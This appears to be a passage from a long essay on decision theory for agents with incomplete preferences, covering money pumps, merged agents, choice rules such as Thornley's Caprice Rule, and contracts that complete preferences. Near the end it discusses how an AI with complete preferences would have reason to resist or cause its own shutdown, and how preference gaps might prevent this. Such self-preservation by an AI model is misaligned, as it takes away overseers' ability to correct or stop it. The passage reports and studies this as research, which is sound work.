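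The table applies the formula to the parties with ranges 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8 and to several agents that they could form.

| Agent | Range of w | Smallest share left after one round trip |
|---|---|---|
| First party | 0.2–0.4 | 37.5% |
| Second party | 0.6–0.8 | 37.5% |
| Complete merged agent | 0.5 | 100% |
| Merged agent with equal weights | 0.4–0.6 | 44% |
| Merged agent with weights from ¼ to ¾ | 0.3–0.7 | 18% |
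| Merged agent that ranks options only where the parties agree | 0.2–0.8 | 6% |

A merger can thus make the parties more or less exposed to money pumps. With equal weights, the merged agent is slightly less exposed than either party was alone, but if it ranks options only where the parties agree, it can lose almost everything in one round trip. This second kind of merger increases exposure even more when the parties have complete preferences. With w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, neither party can lose anything this way alone, but the merged agent has the range 0.3–0.7 and can lose 82 percent.

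The Pareto* principle requires the merged agent to keep the parties' shared indecision, which limits how safe they can make it. If their ranges are 0.2–0.6 and 0.4–0.8, the merged agent's range must include everything from 0.4 to 0.6. As long as it trades short-sightedly, an exploiter can take at least 56 percent of its holding in one round trip. The losses compound, so less than 9 percent might remain after three round trips.

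### Giving each party a veto

The obvious precaution is to let each party veto any trade. Suppose parties with w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 form a merged agent that trades only if at least one of them gains and neither loses. This is the inertia rule with two utility functions. It stops the single-souring pump at the first trade, because that trade would reduce the first party's utility from 6 to 4.8. Since every trade leaves both parties at least as well off, no series of trades can make either of them worse off.

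The same veto makes the agent forgo a gain in the single-sweetening pump. The first party blocks the trade for (6, 4), although the next trade would have raised its utility to 6.6 and also benefited the second party. The exchange rates limit how much the eager trader can lose in one round trip. The veto agent's missed gains have no such limit, since it would turn down (6, 4) even if the next offer were (0, 100).

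This failure is partly due to short-sightedness rather than preference gaps. An agent with complete preferences and w = 0.5 that considers only the current trade refuses to exchange (0, 10) for (6, 3), because its utility would fall from 5 to 4.5. It also misses (0, 11) if that would have been the next offer. If it looked ahead, it would accept the small temporary loss. How an agent with preference gaps should look ahead is less obvious, because it may not be able to predict its later choices.

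### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson argues that agents with gaps are open to a forcing pump after all. He first derives a principle of precaution. Suppose an agent doesn't prefer Y to X, and can either keep X or move on to a choice between Y and a worse version of X. The principle requires it to keep X. The derivation has four steps, which we can follow in the single-souring pump.

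1. Trading (0, 10) for (6, 4) and then (6, 4) for (0, 9) is irrational as a whole, because it means paying for something that the agent could have kept for free.
2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice.
3. The second choice is not irrational. By a principle called *decision-tree separability*, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. By then, (0, 10) is no longer available, and the agent has no preference between (6, 4) and (0, 9).
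4. So the first choice is irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does later, so the first trade is irrational even if the agent would go on to keep (6, 4).

An agent that follows the principle is safe from the single-souring pump. But suppose it holds (0, 10) and knows it will receive up to four offers, in the order shown. Accepting an offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves it with (0, 10).

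| Offer | Bundle offered | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 9.5) | Accepts, because refusing could lead to (0, 9) and not to anything it prefers to (0, 9.5) |
| 2 | (0, 9) | May accept or refuse, because refusing leads to (6, 4) |
| 3 | (6, 4) | Accepts, because refusing could lead to (6, 3) and not to anything it prefers to (6, 4) |
| 4 | (6, 3) | May accept or refuse, because refusing leaves it with (0, 10) |

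Backward induction from the last row of the table implies that the agent must accept the first offer, and so it gives up half a unit of the second good for nothing. If the gaps are wide enough to remain after repeated small payments, an exploiter can chain such pumps and demand a large sum at the start.

The argument assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is. Agents with utility sets always meet this condition. If one function gives the first option more utility and another gives the second more, both will still do so after a small enough change to either option.

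A more controversial assumption is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a loss in some possible situation. Gustafsson argues that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on the situations it happens to face. Parties to a merger have less reason to care about rationality in this sense. They want to know how often their agent is likely to meet someone who can exploit it, and how much it would lose.

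### Thornley's Caprice Rule

The agent could also refuse all four offers without acting against a preference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley based a reply on this in 2023. He suggested that agents with gaps adopt a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one they turned down earlier. An agent with this policy can make the first trade in the single-souring pump, because it will then refuse (0, 9).

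Thornley's *Caprice Rule* also covers missed gains. It has two parts:

- Do not make a series of trades that results in X if another available series results in Y, and Y is at least as good as X according to all your utility functions and better according to at least one.
- Choose arbitrarily among the series that remain.

In the single-souring pump, the possible results are (0, 10), (6, 4) and (0, 9). The rule excludes (0, 9) because (0, 10) is better at every w. In the single-sweetening pump, the rule excludes (0, 10) because (0, 11) is better, so the agent makes the first trade and then either keeps (6, 4) or takes (0, 11). The table compares this rule with the two short-sighted rules.

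| Rule | Result of single-souring | Result of single-sweetening |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any trade that is not strictly worse | (0, 9) | (0, 11) |
| Let each party veto | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| Caprice Rule | (0, 10) or (6, 4) | (6, 4) or (0, 11) |

In Gustafsson's series of four offers, the rule excludes (0, 9.5), (0, 9) and (6, 3). The agent refuses the first two offers and then either accepts (6, 4) or refuses the rest.

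The policy of looking back at earlier options never forces the agent to act against a strict preference. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is strictly worse than A, so the agent must take C. If C were strictly worse than B, it would also be strictly worse than A, by transitivity. Both results of turning down A would then be strictly worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. So the policy only decides between options that the agent's preferences leave open. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers it will receive, and that it can use backward induction.

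Agents with cyclic preferences can't protect themselves so easily. If the professor plans to refuse all three of the dean's offers, he will have to turn down C at the end, even though he prefers it to A.

*Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*, which appeared ten years before Thornley's rule, already mentions relying on plans and relying on past decisions as possible defences. It credits the use of plans to writers such as Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman, who study agents that commit to plans, and refers to work by Mandler for the use of past decisions.

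Gustafsson rejects defences of this kind because they conflict with separability. After the first trade, the agent can no longer get (0, 10), so the fact that it once could is a sunk cost, and it is hard to explain why (0, 10) should count against taking (0, 9). Gustafsson also considers the objection that the first trade is harmless if the agent is certain it will break ties in favour of (6, 4). The four steps don't depend on what the agent believes. In Gustafsson's view, the objection works only if breaking the tie the other way would be irrational, and separability implies that it would not be.

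But separability only implies that the agent *may* take (0, 9). It also permits the agent to always decline. The dispute about separability remains important to whether rationality requires complete preferences, but how much a merged agent will lose depends on its actual choices. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule loses nothing in any of these pumps.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a formal rule of this kind and proves results about it for a broad class of decision problems. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if no non-forcing pump does either. An opportunistic agent is therefore also unexploitable, and never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An agent with both properties is *invulnerable*.

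The results don't require transitivity, only *Suzumura consistency*, which rules out cycles of weak preferences that contain a strict preference. For example, an agent may weakly prefer A to B and B to C without being able to rank A and C. For such agents, maximality can permit too much. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A and B, strictly prefers C to B, and can't rank A and C. Maximality permits A, even though it rules out B, which the agent considers equally good.

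*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposed a stricter rule, *Strong Maximality*. The agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, then every option it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one, and so on. In the example, only C remains. If preferences are transitive, the later steps eliminate no further options.

Petersen's *Dynamic Strong Maximality* applies this rule to plans, where a plan specifies what the agent will do in every situation that could arise. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if

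- the plan is strongly maximal among those still open to it, and
- the plan was not already strictly worse than another at an earlier point.

The second condition blocks the single-souring pump. After the first trade, the agent can still get (6, 4) or (0, 9), and both are strongly maximal. But the plan that leads to (0, 9) was worse than keeping (0, 10), so the second condition excludes it. In the single-sweetening pump, the first condition is enough. Petersen confirms in a discussion of the work that the plan of keeping (0, 10) is excluded at the start because the plan that leads to (0, 11) is strictly better.

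Petersen proves that, without uncertainty, agents that are Suzumura consistent and use Strong Maximality are safe from forcing pumps even if they are short-sighted. They can still lose in non-forcing pumps, as the eager trader does. Agents that look ahead and use Dynamic Strong Maximality avoid these too. Petersen considers three of the several theories of how to look ahead.

| Type of agent | How it looks ahead | When it is invulnerable |
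|---|---|---|
| Naive | At each point, it picks a permitted plan for the rest of the problem, without asking whether it will stick to it | Under certainty, and under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated | It predicts its later choices and considers only plans that it would carry out | Under certainty and uncertainty, even if probabilities depend on its plans |
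| Resolute | It picks a plan at the start and carries it out | Under certainty and uncertainty |

For naive agents, the proof shows that a plan is permitted at the start exactly when the rest of it is permitted later. The agent can therefore reconsider at every step without making a series of choices it would have rejected at the start. The exception is problems where, for example, someone predicts the agent's plan and bases their offers on the prediction. Petersen notes that naive agents with complete preferences have the same difficulty.

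Sophisticated agents need a way to handle later choices that their preferences don't settle. Petersen uses a procedure by Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent divides the problem into one version for each way it might make the later choice. It solves each version and then picks one of the solutions it likes best. This procedure can still leave a Suzumura-consistent agent worse off than necessary if the agent follows ordinary Strong Maximality, but not if it follows Dynamic Strong Maximality.

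The result for resolute agents needs no special proof, since they never carry out a plan that was worse than another at the start. Complete agents sometimes have to act against their current preferences to stay resolute, but here the second condition only breaks ties. The theorems for uncertainty also assume that the agent's preferences between plans remain stable as it moves through the problem. The theorems show that gaps in preferences need not cause losses, but not whether such an agent in effect completes its preferences as it goes along.

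In a later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom* (forthcoming, according to PhilPeople), Petersen characterizes the most permissive choice rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

### Offers the agent can't foresee

John Wentworth, who has argued alongside David Lorell that preference gaps lead agents to choose dominated strategies, objects that these defences require too much knowledge. Even an agent that plans ahead may not know which trades it will be able to make. For example, when it decides whether to exchange (0, 10) for (6, 4), it may not know that (0, 11) will be available next.

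Thornley responds by treating the later offer as a chance event. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to being offered (0, 11) for (6, 4). If it makes the first trade and plans to accept the second, it gets a lottery that yields (0, 11) with probability q and (6, 4) otherwise. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent then compares this lottery with keeping (0, 10).

At w = 0.6, the lottery is better for every q, since (6, 4) and (0, 11) are both better than (0, 10). At w = 0.4, the agent gains 0.6 if the offer comes and loses 1.2 if it doesn't, so the lottery is at least as good only if q is at least 2/3. When q is above 2/3, the Caprice Rule requires the first trade. When q is below 2/3, the agent has a gap between the lottery and (0, 10), and the rule permits either choice.

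If the agent keeps (0, 10) and the better offer would have come, it ends up with less than the other plan would have given it. If the offer would not have come, it ends up with (0, 10), which it doesn't prefer to the (6, 4) it would have got from the other plan. So keeping (0, 10) never turns out strictly better than the other plan and sometimes turns out worse. One might conclude that keeping (0, 10) is dominated after all.

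This differs from a complete agent's bad luck in turning down a lottery ticket that would have won. A complete agent that chooses between two plans by expected utility never takes the one that could do worse but couldn't do better, whereas an agent with gaps in its preferences may. But there is good reason to let a merged agent do so. If q is one half, the party with w = 0.4 expects to lose 0.3 units of utility from the trade, because it is as likely to lose 1.2 as to gain 0.6. A rule requiring the trade would favour the other party whenever the better offer was possible, however unlikely.

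An agent may also fail to consider an offer. If it thinks that no further offers will follow once it accepts (6, 4), even Dynamic Strong Maximality permits it to keep (0, 10), and it may regret this when it learns about (0, 11). Petersen attributes this loss to the agent's ignorance. A complete agent with w = 0.5 would be indifferent between (0, 10) and (6, 4) and could make the same mistake. Thornley adds that an agent that never learns what it missed has no reason to change its preferences, but this doesn't settle what a better-informed designer would want for it.

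### Dominance and pseudodominance

One plan *statewise dominates* another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and strictly better in some state. Thornley accepts that a capable agent should never choose a statewise dominated plan. But keeping (0, 10) isn't statewise dominated, because the agent can't rank (6, 4) against (0, 10), so (6, 4) is not at least as good in the state without the better offer.

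A plan *statewise pseudodominates* another if, in every state, its outcome is at least as good as the other's or unranked against it, and in some state it is strictly better. The first trade pseudodominates keeping (0, 10). The objection from unknown offers therefore needs the principle that an agent should prefer a pseudodominating plan. This principle applies to more pairs of plans than statewise dominance does, because it treats unranked outcomes as if they were tied.

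Thornley shows that it leads to cyclic preferences. Here is an example with four plans and two states.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 2 | (6, 3) | (0, 11) |
| 3 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |
| 4 | (0, 9) | (6, 4.5) |

Plan 1 pseudodominates plan 2, because (6, 4) is better than (6, 3) in state 1 and the agent can't rank (6, 4) and (0, 11) in state 2. Likewise, plan 2 pseudodominates plan 3, plan 3 pseudodominates plan 4, and plan 4 pseudodominates plan 1. An agent that followed the principle would have to prefer each plan to the next, and plan 4 to plan 1. Every comparison matches the states in the same way, so the cycle doesn't come from rematching them.

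These plans also cause trouble for a more general version of precaution that Gustafsson discusses. Under it, an option is irrational if one of its possible outcomes is worse than one of an alternative's, and none of the alternative's possible outcomes is worse than any of the option's. If the agent, rather than chance, chooses between the two bundles in plans 2 and 4, this principle excludes all four options. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* rejects a similar principle for lotteries because it too sometimes prohibits everything the agent could do. Gustafsson's pump avoids this problem because it relies only on the narrower principle, which compares an option with a later choice that includes a worse version of that option.

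Pseudodominance has no comparable fallback. An agent that adopted it to miss fewer gains would acquire a cycle of strict preferences like the professor's. If it preferred each plan to the next strongly enough to pay a small fee to switch, an exploiter could force it to pay for a plan it could have kept for free.

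## Would contracts push incomplete agents to complete their preferences?

A merged agent that lets each party veto any trade can't be exploited, but it misses gains. The parties could recover some of these gains through contracts in which each gives up a veto if the other does the same. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the parties have a reason to keep signing such contracts until the merged agent's preferences are complete. They apply the same argument to a single agent with gaps in its preferences, which could commit in advance to filling them.

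### Committees with vetoes

The argument reverses a position Wentworth took in 2019. He described an agent that prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese but won't trade either topping for the other. A committee of two behaves the same way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can block a trade. Wentworth argued more generally that if there are finitely many states and an agent's preferences contain no cycles, some committee of members with complete preferences makes exactly the same trades. This is the counterpart, for choices without risk, of representing an agent by a utility set.

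Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders refuse any deal that makes them worse off, so an outsider can't pump money out of the market as a whole. Yet the market need not have a utility function, because its response to an offer can depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Wentworth concluded that committees were often a better model of real systems than single utility maximizers.

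Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that competent traders would not forgo such gains. In his example, Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms, and the market receives two offers. One takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The other gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be two peppers ahead and Bob would have what he started with, so she could give him one pepper and both would gain.

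Side payments aren't always necessary. Suppose Alice and Bob know that a coin flip will decide which of two offers they get. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob one dollar, and the other does the reverse. After the flip, whoever would lose the dollar would veto the offer, but both gain by agreeing beforehand to accept either one. Soares persuaded Wentworth, who then worked out the argument with David Lorell.

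### The pizza contract

In their example, John and David share a pizza and disagree about toppings.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair start with one pizza and receive a few random offers to replace it, which they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but together they can't rank anchovy against either. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* when one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. The small-improvement test checks for the same pattern. In the two-goods example, an agent with w ranging from 0.4 to 0.6 prefers (0, 11) to (0, 10) but can't rank (6, 4) against either.

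John and David both want to move from mushroom to pepperoni. They could do so by way of anchovy, but John vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the move from anchovy to pepperoni. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. As a pair, they now rank the toppings completely, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

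To check that both gain, suppose they start with cheese and receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. The contract changes the result of only two of the nine equally likely sequences of offers. If mushroom comes first and anchovy second, they end up with anchovy instead of mushroom, so John loses 1 and David gains 2. If anchovy comes first and pepperoni second, they end up with pepperoni instead of anchovy, so John gains 2 and David loses 1.

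| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 | 19/9 | 19/9 |
| With the contract | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |

The chance of anchovy stays the same, and a ninth of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

### Randomized completion

The contract can also lower the chance of anchovy. Suppose the first offer is as before, but the second is pepperoni half the time, mushroom a third of the time and anchovy a sixth of the time. With vetoes, each man's expected utility is 13/6, or about 2.17. Under the contract, David would often have to give up anchovy for pepperoni and would seldom get anchovy in place of mushroom. The chance of anchovy would fall from 1/3 to 2/9, and David's expected utility to about 2.11.

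Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem by randomizing the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with probability 1/3, decided by a random draw when they sign. The chance of anchovy is again 1/3. The chance of mushroom falls from 1/6 to 1/9, the chance of pepperoni rises from 1/2 to 5/9, and each man expects 20/9, or about 2.22.

The general argument works the same way. Let B be better than A, and let C be unranked against both. Suppose the agent trades A for C with one probability and C for B with another. If making both trades for certain would leave the agent with C more often than before, one can lower the first probability until C is exactly as common as it was. If it would leave the agent with C less often, one can lower the second instead. Either way, the agent ends up with B more often and A less often, which every party welcomes.

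Preferences without strong incompleteness offer no such gain, and they already fit a utility function. Suppose an agent has no preference between x and y, and none between y and z. It then can't prefer x to z or z to x, because y would be unranked against both and the preferences would be strongly incomplete. The options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a preference between any two options from different groups. Between any two groups, these preferences all point the same way. If x were better than y, and y better than some x′ from x's group, then x would be better than x′ by transitivity, which contradicts there being no preferences inside a group. So one can rank the groups and number them in order, and the numbers are utilities.

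Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences of this kind are stable. As long as preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract makes every party better off, and if the parties can sign any contract, only a breakdown in bargaining would stop them from signing one. One commenter objected that a randomized contract can still miss gains, as John and David's does whenever David keeps his veto and anchovy comes before pepperoni. The reply was that the contract only has to be an improvement, not the best one possible, to show that the parties would not keep their vetoes.

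### When there is nothing to trade

According to the argument, every strongly incomplete agent makes a strict gain, but the gain depends on where the agent starts. Suppose John and David start with mushroom instead of cheese and again receive two evenly drawn offers.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 4/9 | 0 | 5/9 | 23/9 | 14/9 |
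| With the contract | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 20/9 | 20/9 |

The same contract now makes John worse off. Randomizing can't help, because anchovy never occurs while the vetoes are in force, so any chance that John gives up his veto creates some chance of anchovy. Randomizing works only if the parties would already end up with the third option some of the time, so that one of them can give up some of that chance.

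No other contract about pizza would help John either. With the vetoes, he gets pepperoni whenever someone offers it and keeps mushroom otherwise, which is the best he could do if he decided alone. David would have to offer him something other than pizza. The pair still has strongly incomplete preferences, but in this situation it already acts like a single agent with John's utility function.

### The link to Harsanyi's weights

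The contract's ranking is also the one Harsanyi's theorem gives for equal weights. Adding the two men's utilities gives mushroom 3, anchovy 4, pepperoni 5 and sausage 8. Other weights can produce other rankings. The table shows what each ranking yields when the pair start with cheese and receive two evenly drawn offers.

| Ranking of the three toppings | David's share of the weight | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
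|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | Less than 1/3 | 22/9 | 16/9 |
| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 20/9 | 20/9 |
| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | More than 2/3 | 16/9 | 22/9 |

The first ranking is John's, and the last is David's. If a coin toss decided which of them was in charge, each would expect 19/9, the same as with the vetoes.

More generally, if the parties can randomize, the combinations of expected utilities they can reach form a convex set. If they can't improve a combination for one party without hurting another, it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Efficient contracts therefore lead to Harsanyi's formula even if we don't assume that the merged agent has complete preferences. But the weights depend on the situation. Parties who start with mushroom may end up giving John all the weight, and if several rankings are efficient, the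 parties must bargain over which to adopt.

### What the argument takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell discuss several weaknesses themselves. Their parties are short-sighted when they trade, since each considers only whether the new pizza is better than the current one, yet they sign a contract for the sake of future trades. This combination makes most sense if the planning comes from outside the agent. A designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, or evolution or machine-learning training might shape them.

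If the parties are far-sighted throughout, they may want a pizza because of what they can trade it for. For example, if vegetarians nearby are offering sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David should want mushroom even though neither likes it much. The argument then has to use the value of holding a pizza at a given time instead of the utility of eating it. That value can change, since mushroom becomes less useful as the time for trading runs out, or if there turn out to be few vegetarians. A contract that fixes a ranking of toppings may therefore be a bad one, and the parties would have to agree on a policy for responding to events.

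The parties may also disagree about which offers to expect. Suppose John is sure the second offer will be anchovy, and David is sure it will be pepperoni. John expects the contract only to turn some mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David expects it only to turn some anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. Each expects to lose, so neither signs, with or without randomization. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might restore the gain, since two people with different beliefs can both expect to profit from a bet.

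Contracts may also take effort to arrange. In the first example, each man gains only a ninth of a unit of utility, which a little haggling could use up. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if a real market has incomplete preferences, a third party could profit by arranging the missing contracts and keeping a share of the gains.

### Thornley's replies

Elliott Thornley, whose proposal for using incomplete preferences in AI prompted the argument, objected that it considers only the short-sighted veto rule. An agent that plans ahead under the Caprice Rule would never use the vetoes in the first example, because the contract's policy is better according to both utility functions. This agent already gets the gain, so it would gain nothing more by signing. It also doesn't have to adopt the contract's ranking, since the rule permits any of the three rankings in the table above.

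A short-sighted agent misses the gain, but it never learns of this and so is under no pressure to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer may have a reason to complete such an agent's preferences. But this differs from the traditional claim that capable agents will see for themselves that only complete preferences protect them from loss.

Thornley also doubts that completing the preferences always helps the designer. In the two-goods example, suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between (0, 10) and (6, 4), and two situations are equally likely. In one, taking (6, 4) lets it switch later to (0, 11). In the other, taking (0, 10) lets it switch later to (7, 5). If the agent takes (0, 10) with probability p, it passes up a better version of its choice with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p). This equals one half for any p, so committing the agent to either bundle doesn't lower the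 probability.

However, the designer could still improve the results by changing what the agent does at the second choice. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it has a gap in its preferences, it ends up with (0, 10) and (6, 4) 37.5 percent of the time each, and with (0, 11) and (7, 5) 12.5 percent of the time each. If the designer gives it complete preferences with w = 0.5, it is indifferent at the first choice but always switches at the second, and it ends up with each of the four bundles 25 percent of the time. This change raises expected utility under every utility function in the agent's set. Completing the agent's preferences therefore helps even here, although a far-sighted agent could do better.

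Wentworth gave two answers to the point about planning. One was that even far-sighted agents don't know which offers they will receive, which led to the dispute over dominance and pseudodominance. The other was that Thornley's examples contain very few possible trades. An agent gains nothing from acquiring a preference about an offer that has no chance of arising, but Wentworth expected such cases to matter less in a world with many possible trades. Petersen replied that the results about Dynamic Strong Maximality hold for decision problems of any size.

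### Would an agent protect its gaps?

Wentworth also noticed that in Thornley's examples the agent never actively prefers to stay incomplete. Thornley agrees that this is a serious limitation. Agents usually have a reason to protect their existing preferences. If an agent prefers (0, 11) to (0, 10), it won't want anyone to reverse that preference, because it would then choose (0, 10) when it could have had (0, 11). But it has no such reason to protect a preferential gap between (0, 10) and (6, 4). If someone gives it a preference for (0, 10), it will later choose (0, 10) over (6, 4), which isn't a mistake by its current preferences.

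Strictly, the agent has a preferential gap, rather than indifference, between getting (0, 10) for certain and tossing a coin between (0, 10) and (6, 4), so a small payment may not determine whether it accepts the change. But if it plans ahead, it won't pay to have the gap filled, because it can choose (0, 10) and keep the money. It has no reason to complete its preferences or to stop others from doing so.

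Thornley mentions two possible ways to preserve the gaps in an agent's preferences. Tim L. Williamson has argued that filling one gap often leads an agent to make other choices that look bad from its current point of view, though Thornley was not convinced by a short version of the argument. One could also train an agent to want to keep its pattern of preferences, but Thornley would not want to rely on this.

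### Does repeated choice complete preferences?

An agent might also complete its preferences without intending to. The Caprice Rule forbids it to choose anything worse than an option it turned down earlier, so each choice can restrict later ones. Wentworth suggested that the agent is therefore completing its preferences one decision at a time. Thornley replied that the agent would have to face a very wide range of choices to complete them, and might never do so.

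*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the term *trammelling* for this process, in which fewer options remain permissible as the agent makes more choices. Petersen argues that it doesn't occur if the agent foresees its possible choices, or at least assigns probabilities to them. Such an agent selects a whole plan at the start, and following the plan adds no preferences. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may plan to go to the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have planned to go to the water.

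The matter is different if the agent faces a choice it had not considered. In the single-souring pump, suppose it trades (0, 10) for (6, 4) without expecting the later offer of (0, 9). An extension of Dynamic Strong Maximality to unforeseen choices requires it to refuse that offer, as if it preferred (6, 4) to (0, 9).

Petersen proves three limits on this effect for problems without chance events:

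- If the unforeseen choices contain no new options, no trammelling occurs.
- If preferences are transitive, the agent may still choose freely among available options that are unranked against one another and not worse than any other option in the problem.
- If the options fall into classes, such that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but none from different classes, the choice stays free among at least as many options as there are classes, however many choices the agent makes.

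The last result is the strongest, but its assumption rarely fits a merged agent. In the two-goods example, (11, 11) is better than both (0, 10) and (6, 4), so all three would have to be in the same class. But the agent can't rank (0, 10) against (6, 4). Sausage causes the same problem for John and David. The assumption fits agents that care about separate matters and never weigh one against another.

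Wentworth's objection to these results is that all the trammelling happens at the start, when the agent selects a plan. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Whether it could have selected another plan doesn't matter if one cares about what it actually does.

Petersen replied that a complete agent would behave differently from an incomplete one across choice problems. An incomplete agent offered (0, 10), (0, 11) and (6, 4) may take either (0, 11) or (6, 4). A complete agent would do this only if it were indifferent between the two, and it would then fail the small-improvement test because it would always choose (6.1, 4.1) over (0, 11).

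Both points are correct, but they apply to different situations. Within one problem, if the agent can randomize over plans, its plan maximizes a weighted sum of its utility functions, as an efficient contract does, so its behaviour is consistent with a completion of its preferences. If it later faces a new problem and selects a new plan, it may act on a different completion. A merged agent that selects one plan for its whole existence never makes a second selection, so an observer might never find evidence that its preferences are incomplete.

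Under a stricter test that Wentworth later proposed, the agent must refuse to pay for a switch in either direction. Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't guarantee this. An agent that holds (0, 10) may pay a small fee to end up with (5.9, 3.9), because it has a preferential gap between the two. Petersen pointed out that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to rule out such payments.

### Training gaps in or out

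Thornley wants AI systems to have gaps in their preferences so that people can shut them down. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either a longer or a shorter existence, and so has a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Exact indifference is fragile, since any small improvement to one option would make the agent prefer it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states Thornley's alternative, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, which allows the agent to prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. The agent can then work hard for the best result at each length without trying to change the length.

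Such preferences are strongly incomplete, because a long history with two coins is better than a long history with one, and a short history is unranked against both. Wentworth and Lorell therefore presented their argument as bad news for the proposal. But the preferences can fit the assumption of Petersen's strongest result, with one class for each length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since trained agents in small simulated grid worlds with a reward that discounts lengths the agents have already chosen. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the agents learned to choose almost evenly among the available lengths and to pursue their goals almost optimally within each. Training can thus produce this behaviour in simple settings, though nobody deliberately trained these agents against it afterwards.

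Nobody designed language models to have gaps, and it is unclear how close their preferences are to complete. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but that later tests have cast doubt on the strength of this effect. For one such test, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 series of seven statements, each series describing successively better versions of one outcome, and asked models to choose between these and 30 fixed alternatives. Models should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average, they met this standard in only 59.5 percent of the 3,000 pairings of a series with an alternative, ranging from 10.1 percent for a model without further training to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6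 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, but larger models did not consistently do better. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often when they reasoned before answering.

These tests can't easily separate gaps from contradictions. Ajayi and colleagues forced the models to choose, so an agent that picks arbitrarily where its preferences have gaps would often fail their test without contradicting any preference. A model could also get a perfect score on the "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) and still have gaps everywhere, because the index is the probability that the model picks one of the options on offer.

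Developers could nevertheless train gaps away without looking for them. Andrews proposes penalizing models during training when no single utility function can explain their choices. Suppose an agent with w from 0.4 to 0.6 buys (0, 10) for $11 when the first good costs $1 and the second $1.10, and buys (6, 4) for $10.60 when the prices are swapped. The other bundle would have cost less each time, so no utility function that always favours more of both goods can explain both purchases. The agent's gaps permit both, but it would incur a penalty that it could avoid by always acting on the same completion.

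## How would agents with incomplete preferences bargain over the terms of a merger?

When several contracts are efficient, as in the pizza example, the parties still have to bargain over which one to sign. In Harsanyi's formula, this amounts to bargaining over the weights. Standard bargaining theory picks out a single agreement, but it requires one utility function per party. A party with a utility set has many utility functions, and different ones lead to different agreements.

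### The Nash solution with utility sets

In 1950 John Nash described a bargaining problem by the agreements that are possible and the *disagreement point*, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

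- No other agreement is better for both parties.
- Parties in symmetric positions gain equally.
- The scale of each utility function makes no difference.
- Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the result.

Models of haggling also support it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes models in which the parties take turns making offers, and delay hurts them because talks may break down or because they discount the future.

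To apply this to the two-goods example, suppose that the parties get (7, 7) if they don't merge. If they do, a merged agent with weight w on the first good can produce the bundle

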